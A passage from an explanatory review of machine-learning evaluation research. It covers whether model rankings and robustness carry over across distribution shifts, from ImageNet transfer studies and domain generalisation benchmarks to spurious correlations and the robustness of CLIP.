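The 0.99 correlation depended on training all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues instead used networks that others had published, the correlation nearly disappeared. They traced this to a few training settings that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. For one family of networks, those settings changed accuracy on the new datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 designs. A small lead on ImageNet can therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on new datasets, even when the overall trend is strong.

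In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could. It has the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each, but none of the same classes. Software chose the pictures from a web collection by matching captions to class names, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A network could tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures 97% of the time, so the two datasets are very different by the standard of Name That Dataset.

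They trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s. They already knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet and might have kept adjusting the training until the same ranking appeared, so they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance.

The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on the new dataset as on ImageNet, but their scores were much lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%. The best design scored about 1.5 times as much as AlexNet on both datasets, though its lead in percentage points shrank from 28 to about 20.

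The result is striking, but the nine models were milestones spread over a decade, which makes their order easier to preserve than that of competing models from a single year. Some of the nine were nearly tied, and retraining might have changed their order. When Salaudeen and Hardt altered the test images, for example by blurring or cropping them, the top two models swapped places, but they did so on both datasets.

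Results on text are similar. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 methods for answering questions about a passage, published between 2016 and 2020, separately on each of 32 benchmarks. For every pair of benchmarks they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on both and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

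Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. At 0.69, two benchmarks rank roughly 30 of the 190 possible pairs of methods in opposite orders. The three lowest correlations all involved DROP, a benchmark that requires reasoning with numbers.

The agreement did not extend to every benchmark. On bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, methods tended to score either near 100% or near chance, so the scores gave little basis for ranking them. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark out of random words, where the answer depended on matching similar words in the question and the passage. It ranked older methods much as the human-written benchmarks did, but it did not show the large advantage of newer methods that start from a network already trained on general text, because that training did not help with random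 words.

### Datasets collected for practical use

All 12 of Kornblith and colleagues' datasets came from the web, as did ImageNet. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets that experts had put together for a practical purpose: camera-trap pictures, retinal photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease, microscope images of proteins, images of skin lesions, images of diseased cassava leaves, and satellite images. They fine-tuned 19 ImageNet models on each dataset and carefully tuned the training.

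Across all models from AlexNet upwards, those that scored higher on ImageNet generally scored higher on the other datasets too. Most of that trend disappeared among models above 70% on ImageNet. The table gives the expected gain on each dataset, on a scale of 0 to 100, from ten more points on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Gain for ten more ImageNet points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Protein images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
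| Camera traps | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaves | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The satellite result is weak evidence about transfer, because nearly every model scored above 98.5% and had almost no room to improve. Models had more room to improve on the retinal photographs. The winner of a public competition on that dataset scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians, and Fang and colleagues raised their own models' scores by at least 0.03 with larger images, more data and more varied training pictures. After those changes, a 152-layer network scored 0.890 and a 50-layer network of the same family scored 0.896, even though the deeper network is better on ImageNet.

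### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | What it compared | New data | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | ImageNet test set, rebuilt | Almost entirely |
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 network designs | 12 web datasets | Yes after ImageNet training; weakly from scratch on small datasets |
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 9 network designs | 1,000 new classes of web pictures, with noisy labels | Exactly |
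| Liu and colleagues | 20 question-answering methods | 32 text benchmarks | Mostly, among those written by people |
| Fang and colleagues | 19 ImageNet models | 6 practical image datasets | Weakly, above 70% on ImageNet |

The narrow band of strong models that Fang and colleagues tested does not seem to explain why they found little relationship. Kornblith and colleagues' networks covered a similar band, from 71.6% to 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and still showed a strong relationship. The training procedure does not seem to be responsible either, because Fang and colleagues used their own procedure on CIFAR-10 and reproduced the earlier result. The training sets in the two studies were also of similar size.

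The two studies report their results differently, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Kornblith and colleagues' 0.96 is based on accuracy averaged over 12 datasets, which cancels out much of the noise. Fang and colleagues give a figure for each dataset, and the retinal dataset had only 732 test pictures, too few to separate models that differ by a point or two.

The remaining explanation, which Fang and colleagues favour, is the source of the pictures. Researchers kept the designs that did well on web photographs, so it would not be surprising if those designs also did well on other web photographs, including ImageNot's. The source cannot explain everything, because protein images look nothing like web photographs and yet showed the largest gains. With six datasets, it is hard to say more about the cause. For every practical dataset except the satellite images, Fang and colleagues found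 that a model's average result on the other practical datasets helped to predict its result, even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. So models seem to rank in a partly similar order across the practical datasets, and ImageNet accuracy does not fully capture that order.

### Rankings as the product of a benchmark

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both ImageNot and the caption study, and Salaudeen argue from results like these that a good benchmark's main job is to rank models reliably, and that accuracy figures matter less. Hardt's book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, makes the same contrast between rankings and scores. He is also critical of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine, which interviewed him in October, reports in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

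Hardt emphasises model rankings. If only the order matters, noisy labels may be good enough, and a benchmark could cost much less to build.

The evidence for Hardt's view is strongest at the third step on the ladder of claims, the same task with data from another source, and there it covers only rankings. ImageNot and the bird and aircraft datasets go a little further up the ladder because their classes are new, but they are still web pictures with one label each. Medical images belong higher up, and for them the rankings became unreliable among good models. A clinic choosing between two good models for its retinal photographs would learn little from their ImageNet scores, and would do better to fine-tune both and test them on its own patients' pictures.

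## Are models that score higher also more robust?

Models that did better on the original ImageNet test set also did better on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt version. So a new model that beats an old one on shifted data may be a better classifier overall, with no special ability to cope with the shift. Anyone who claims that a model is robust needs a way to separate that ability from overall accuracy.

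### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure called *effective robustness*. It is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy one would expect from its ordinary score. To find the expected figure, they tested many models trained in the usual way and fitted a line:

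logit(shifted accuracy) = a × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A straight line fitted on the logit scale, unlike one fitted to raw percentages, cannot predict an accuracy above 100%.

If a = 1 and b = −0.6, the predicted logit of accuracy is 0.6 lower on shifted data than on ordinary data, which multiplies the odds by about 0.55. A model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so its predicted odds on shifted data are 1.65 to 1, or 62.2% accuracy. The same calculation predicts 75.7% for a model with 85% ordinary accuracy. If both models perform as predicted, replacing the weaker one with the stronger one gains 13.5 points on shifted data, although neither has any effective robustness. A model that scores 75% on ordinary data and 68% on shifted data has 5.8 points of effective robustness, but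 its shifted accuracy is still below the stronger model's 75.7%.

The drop in accuracy is a poor substitute for this measure. Two models on the same line both do exactly as well as expected, but the drop is 12.8 points for the one with 75% ordinary accuracy and 9.3 points for the one with 85%.

Effective robustness can also mislead, because a change that lowers a model's accuracy on both the original and shifted tests may still raise it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the altered model's accuracy on the shifted test minus the original model's. The two measures gave conflicting results for networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. On a test that scores a model on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for versions of ResNet-50, a standard network, this training lowered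 accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which came from attempts to improve robustness. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy very well on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. It predicted accuracy slightly less well on one of two sets of video frames. Most of the special training methods gave no effective robustness on these natural shifts, meaning no accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. Success against artificial changes such as added noise rarely carried over to the natural shifts.

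Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. One network trained with Google's collection of 300 million pictures had 1.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on the same collection had −0.2. (CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures, later became the best-known exception above the line.)

### How often the line holds

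*Accuracy on the Line* extended the test to more than 3,000 trained models and to data well beyond ImageNet. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images, to modern networks. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that a straight line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
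|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
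| Camera traps, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera traps, from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Except for the camera traps, these fits are very close. More training, different settings or a larger sample of the same training data moved models along the line but not off it. As with the ImageNet rankings, a close fit across such a wide range of models is less reliable for comparing models whose scores differ by only a point or two.

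The relationship had clear exceptions. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images in which a model must detect breast cancer that has spread. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. The trend was also irregular on a different split of the camera-trap data.

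A simple theoretical model in the same paper helps to explain both the lines and the exceptions. Suppose there are two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers scattered around yμ with spread σ. A linear classifier weighs these numbers according to a direction θ of length 1. Its ordinary accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift move the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is some direction of length 1, and change the spread to γσ. Substituting these values gives

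Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale much as the logit does. If Δ is a random direction unrelated to the classifier, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, which is small when d is large, so every classifier lies close to one line with slope α/γ. But if the shift opposes the features that some classifiers rely on, θ·Δ is large and negative for those classifiers, and they fall well below the line.

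Real images and networks are far more complicated than this, but the formula suggests that accuracy on the line depends on shifts being unrelated to what the models have learned to exploit.

### Methods designed for new domains

Researchers have proposed many *domain generalisation* methods, which train models to cope with unfamiliar data. These methods use training data from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, to learn patterns that hold in all of them. Some train the network to represent every source similarly. Others train it to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in every source.

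*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for comparing domain generalisation methods fairly. DomainBed initially included seven image datasets and nine algorithms. One algorithm was ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training data and minimises the average error.

For each dataset, they hid one source, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate, and repeated the whole study three times. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

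Much of their attention went to how researchers choose among the settings. In an ordinary experiment, one keeps the settings that do best on held-out data from the same source as the test. In domain generalisation no such data should be available, and some earlier papers did not explain how they had made the choice. If they had used the test data, their results were too optimistic. DomainBed compares three procedures:

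- choose the settings that do best on held-out data from the training sources;
- leave out each training source in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the missing one;
- choose with labelled data from the hidden source, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call an oracle and do not consider a valid way to run a benchmark.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concluded that ordinary training, carefully done, was as good as the best methods in the field. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, models trained this way averaged 85.7% accuracy on styles held out of training, against 84.5% for the best published result. On Office-Home, another collection in four styles, they averaged 67.5% against 65.5%.

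These comparisons with published results are a little unfair to the special methods, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS. The comparison within DomainBed avoids this problem because every method uses the same network on a given dataset. It is good evidence that many reported gains came from differences in networks, settings and procedures.

DomainBed includes artificial shifts such as rotated digits, so its results might not apply to the changes practitioners meet. The ten datasets in WILDS have natural shifts and are a harder test. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excelled on artificial tasks still had large performance gaps on WILDS. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite several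 studies, including the original WILDS paper, as evidence that no proposed method consistently beats ordinary training on DomainBed and WILDS.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends pretraining networks without labels or training them from scratch, instead of the usual pretraining on labelled pictures. A network pretrained on a large labelled collection may already have seen pictures much like those in the "unseen" source. The paper also recommends testing on several hidden sources instead of one.

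### Shifts that leave shortcuts intact

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training does well on these benchmarks because they lack the shifts that would expose its weaknesses, rather than because it produces robust models. They are concerned with *spurious correlations*, patterns that help on the training data but do not hold elsewhere.

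Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to use chest tubes as a cue for collapsed lungs in X-rays. The X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a tube because doctors insert one after diagnosing the condition. Such a model could miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

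A benchmark exposes this weakness only if the cue stops working in the shifted data. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), states that the correlation between the cue and the label must either reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

An example with invented numbers shows why a small weakening is not enough. Suppose half the X-rays in every test show a collapsed lung. One model uses the appearance of the lung and is right 80% of the time at any hospital. Another predicts a collapsed lung whenever the X-ray shows a tube. At the training hospital, a tube appears in 90% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others, so the second model is right 92.5% of the time.

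At a second hospital, a tube appears in only 70% of the collapsed-lung pictures. The tube model's accuracy falls to 82.5%, but it still beats the model that examines the lung. A benchmark built from these two hospitals would therefore score the tube model higher, even though it relies on a shortcut. The lung model does better only when fewer than 65% of the collapsed-lung pictures show a tube. At a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment, that share might be 10%, and the tube model would be right 52.5% of the time.

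Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark *misspecified* if its shifts do not meet the condition, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift does meet it. They examined leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most display accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets cannot test robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend that researchers favour datasets without accuracy on the line.

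Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's artificial datasets, was designed to meet the condition. It consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the model must decide which of two groups each digit belongs to. Colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in two of the sources, but only 10% of the time in the third. A model that used colour alone would therefore score about 85% on the first two sources and 10% on the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods had high accuracy on the first two sources and poor accuracy on the third.

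The argument is convincing for the special training methods. A method meant to stop models from using shortcuts has nothing to improve on a benchmark where shortcuts still work. DomainBed's result therefore leaves open whether these methods help under a harsher shift.

Benchmarks with accuracy on the line can still be useful. A conservation group that installs new cameras wants to know how well a model will work on their images, and a test on images from real new cameras is relevant whether or not any correlation reverses. A benchmark can also lack a line without meeting the condition. The noise added to CIFAR-10 weakened the line without reversing any spurious correlation. For Camelyon17, *Accuracy on the Line* suggests that similarity between images from the same slide or hospital may add to the scatter. A researcher who selected datasets only because they lacked a line could therefore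 include some that are merely noisy.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's performance on shifted data fail on datasets whose subgroups have strong spurious correlations. The failure did not occur when the researchers divided PACS by type of object, which creates subgroups without such correlations.

### When better scores come with worse robustness

If some models rely on a strong shortcut more than others, those models will score higher on ordinary data and lower on data where the shortcut misleads. The correlation between the two scores across models is then negative, rather than just weaker.

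*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) showed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can be less accurate on new data, even outside artificial examples. The researchers took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the final layer of each from ten random starting points, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every starting network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy on familiar hospitals rose.

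The pattern was faint at first because the models' ordinary scores were so similar. It became obvious when the researchers used a training method that encourages models to rely on different features, which produces a wider range of scores. Accuracy at the new hospital initially rose with ordinary accuracy, then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this downward trend. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ordinary scores and very different scores at the new hospital. Choosing settings by ordinary accuracy, as DomainBed's first selection procedure does, also hides the trend, because it discards models that have lower ordinary accuracy but perform better elsewhere.

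Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one, models had to sort research abstracts into 172 subjects, with training and test data from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, reverses the association between birds and backgrounds by design, so its result is less surprising.

Many of Teney and colleagues' comparisons are between snapshots of a single training run or small variations on one network. They show that training for the best ordinary score can be a mistake, but they are weaker evidence that better network designs are less robust. Teney and colleagues also say that it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. The trade-off is not inevitable on Camelyon17, since they note that methods with extra knowledge of the task beat their best models on data from both familiar and new hospitals.

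Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relationship. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use some irrelevant detail of the example. This may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, but it makes the model vulnerable to shifts that change those details.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on satellite pictures. They arranged the training data so that the region was a clue to the object in the picture, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 models in various ways and tested them on pictures without the artificial clue.

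| Training condition | Relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, learned perfectly | Positive |
| Noisy labels, learned perfectly | Negative |
| Noisy labels, not learned perfectly | Positive, but weaker |

In this experiment, the spurious clue alone did not remove the positive trend between ordinary and shifted scores, and neither did noisy labels that the models had not fully memorised. Few practical datasets have labels as noisy as these. With correct labels, the models had a false clue in training that disappeared in testing, yet better ordinary scores still tended to go with better shifted scores. A positive trend is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains no spurious correlations.

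In a simpler simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets with noisy labels raised accuracy on ordinary test data but lowered it on shifted data, because they contained more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

### Subsets that an average hides

Even where the line holds for a whole test set, it may fail for some of the examples in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. It has four steps:

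1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure their ordinary accuracy.
2. Record which examples in the shifted test set each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which shifted accuracy has the most negative correlation with ordinary accuracy.
4. Measure that correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

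| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

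Some reversals were large. The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures, which included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. The pictures left out were more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

One objection is that anyone who searches thousands of examples for a bad subset will find one. The theory in *Accuracy on the Line* partly supports this objection, since it predicts that the linear trend between original and shifted accuracy can fail if someone who knows the models chooses the shift. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of pictures selected because a particular ResNet-50 got them wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger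 models, a bend caused by how the pictures were selected.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues measured the final correlations on separate models, so the subsets cannot merely reflect the quirks of the models used in the search. The result was weaker but still held when the two groups contained different families of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the pictures that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce a reversal. The search worked less well on PACS, where a subset with 60% of the sketches had a correlation of 0.01 and only a small subset had a clearly negative one.

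These checks counter the objection that the reversals are a statistical accident, but they do not show that better models do worse on 77% of chest X-rays. Images that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, barely affect the correlation, so a large subset can include many of these along with a smaller number that cause the reversal.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. If an X-ray that shows disease is labelled as clear, a good model will contradict the label more often than a poor one and be marked wrong. Comparing the subset with the most frequently misclassified pictures does not fully rule this out, because weaker models' answers may match many of the wrong labels. However, models trained on both images and text, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested zero-shot, had positive correlations on the selected subsets. This is some evidence against the explanation, since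 wrong labels should have counted against the better of these models too. It is not decisive, because the public datasets may have been in these models' training data.

It also matters whether the subsets correspond to recognisable groups. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues describe them as coherent, and the best evidence comes from the chest X-rays, which have medical records attached. The selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the subset, against 61% of the full set. The difference is real but modest, and a doctor could not use it to identify the patients for whom a high-scoring model is a bad choice. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what the subsets of everyday pictures had in common, the models gave inconsistent answers, such as "frost" and "motion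 blur".

OODSelect tested the separate models on the same pictures that the search had selected. A stronger test would define a group in advance, such as patients with a particular lung condition, and collect new X-rays from them. If the models with higher ordinary scores did worse on those X-rays too, the search's choice of pictures could not explain the result.

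## Does training on web-scale data make models robust?

OpenAI's CLIP was the first image model to score far above the trend line on several natural distribution shifts. It was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, about 300 times as many as in ImageNet's training set. Researchers have since disagreed about whether CLIP generalises well to unfamiliar pictures or its training data just included more kinds of picture.

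### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures with their captions. It adjusts both networks so that each picture's list points in nearly the same direction as the list for its own caption, and away from the lists for the other 32,767 captions. An earlier version, trained to predict the exact words of each caption, learned much more slowly.

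To sort pictures into classes, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog". If u is the list for the picture and v_k is the list for the caption of class k, the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(cos(u, v_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u, v_j)/τ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The model learns the number τ in training, and τ controls how strongly the model favours the closest match. The model picks the class with the highest probability. A new set of classes needs only new captions, so CLIP can attempt a task zero-shot. The best version labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

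### The robustness claim

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven shifted versions of ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, patterns and other renditions). A standard ImageNet network made five times as many mistakes on these tests as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

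The team then used ImageNet's training images to fit a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell on four of the other tests, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). Almost all of the improvement was therefore specific to images collected the way ImageNet's were.

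Some of CLIP's advantage came from fitting its captions to each dataset, which has little to do with vision. One of the video tests has a "person" class and ImageNet does not, so researchers who score an ImageNet model on it count predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can simply use the caption "person". Writing captions to suit each dataset raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. The team also checked CLIP's scores on full validation sets throughout its development, so "zero-shot" applies to the model's training but not to its designers' choices.

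Copies of test pictures in the training data do not seem to explain the result. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of pictures from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and raised it by at most 0.6 points. However, the search could not detect test pictures that were similar to training pictures without being near-copies.

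### Which ingredient mattered?

CLIP differed from an ordinary ImageNet model in the number of training images, their source, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-caption pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each difference separately as a possible cause of CLIP's robustness.

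- **Captions.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained some models on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP.
- **Source.** They turned to YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures, and used about 15 million of them. A CLIP model trained on these scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on shifted tests. Another model learned from the pictures alone, then from labels found by searching the captions for class names. It used no language model, yet it scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both were more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.
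- **Prompts.** They tried more than a hundred combinations of wording on a trained CLIP model, including random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.
- **Loss.** Models trained on ImageNet pictures with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.
- **Number of pictures.** Here they relied on the earlier finding that more of the same data moves a model along the line but not off it.

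The remaining explanation was the source of the pictures. The caption experiment is especially convincing because both groups of models were trained on identical pictures. But most of the models in these experiments scored far below CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet, so applying the conclusion to CLIP requires some extrapolation. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of the web pictures, but their experiments do not distinguish this from the simpler possibility that the web contains many pictures like those in the tests.

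### Accuracy on the plane

All of these comparisons used ImageNet to measure ordinary accuracy, but ImageNet is an ordinary test only for models trained on it. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) made a second ordinary test from YFCC pictures, using the pictures' captions to assign ImageNet labels. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted data.

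The models trained on YFCC looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but those trained on ImageNet looked more robust when it was measured on YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ordinary test from a source it did not train on. That lowers the accuracy the line predicts for it on shifted data, so its actual accuracy there looks high by comparison.

Their solution was to predict shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once:

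logit(shifted accuracy) = a₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + a₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

With two ordinary tests, the formula describes a plane instead of a line, which explains the phrase "accuracy on the plane". Effective robustness is then a model's height above that plane.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.5 and b is −0.5. An ImageNet model scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on web pictures, and a web model scores 60% and 80% respectively. The formula predicts about 60% on shifted data for both. If both models score exactly as predicted, neither has any effective robustness. But someone who used only ImageNet as the baseline would see one model fall from 80% to 60% and the other stay at 60%, and would conclude that training on web pictures had made the second model robust.

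Shi and colleagues found much the same with real models, including some trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy from ImageNet only | From ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (37 models) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
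| LAION (14 models) | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| A mixture of both (56 models) | 3.32 | 0.16 |

Adding the second predictor raised R² on ImageNet-R from 0.216 to 0.982. A second predictor can never worsen a regression's fit, but this improvement was far too large to dismiss for that reason. The plane also worked fairly well for models that were not used to fit it. For larger LAION models released by other researchers, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although the plane left an advantage of 7.5 points unexplained on ImageNet-R.

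The method has a serious practical limit, since it requires a test set drawn from each model's training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's.

The web-trained models labelled more drawings correctly than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score, but the plane shows that their accuracy on ordinary web pictures largely predicts this. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the result but keep ImageNet as their reference, because by that standard most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than supervised ones. That choice is reasonable for someone choosing a model to label drawings, but it is a poor basis for claiming that CLIP's training method produces a special ability to handle unfamiliar images.

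### Taking familiar pictures out of the training data

Removing the familiar pictures and training again tests more directly how much familiarity matters. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures plus ImageNet's training set. They measured similarity by the cosine between two pictures' CLIP embeddings. For each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. By this measure, the remaining data were no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's training set was.

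The procedure removed 8.3 million pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to get about 14%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Close lookalikes clearly helped, but most of the advantage over ImageNet-trained models remained after they were removed.

But the deletions left many drawings in place. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could keep sketches of cats. A version of the dataset pruned for six tests at once still contained around 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions, according to a follow-up by much of the same team.

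In a follow-up study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used these labels to build classifiers to sort the rest. They kept only pictures classified with high confidence, which gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, then trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of 57 million pictures.

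| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
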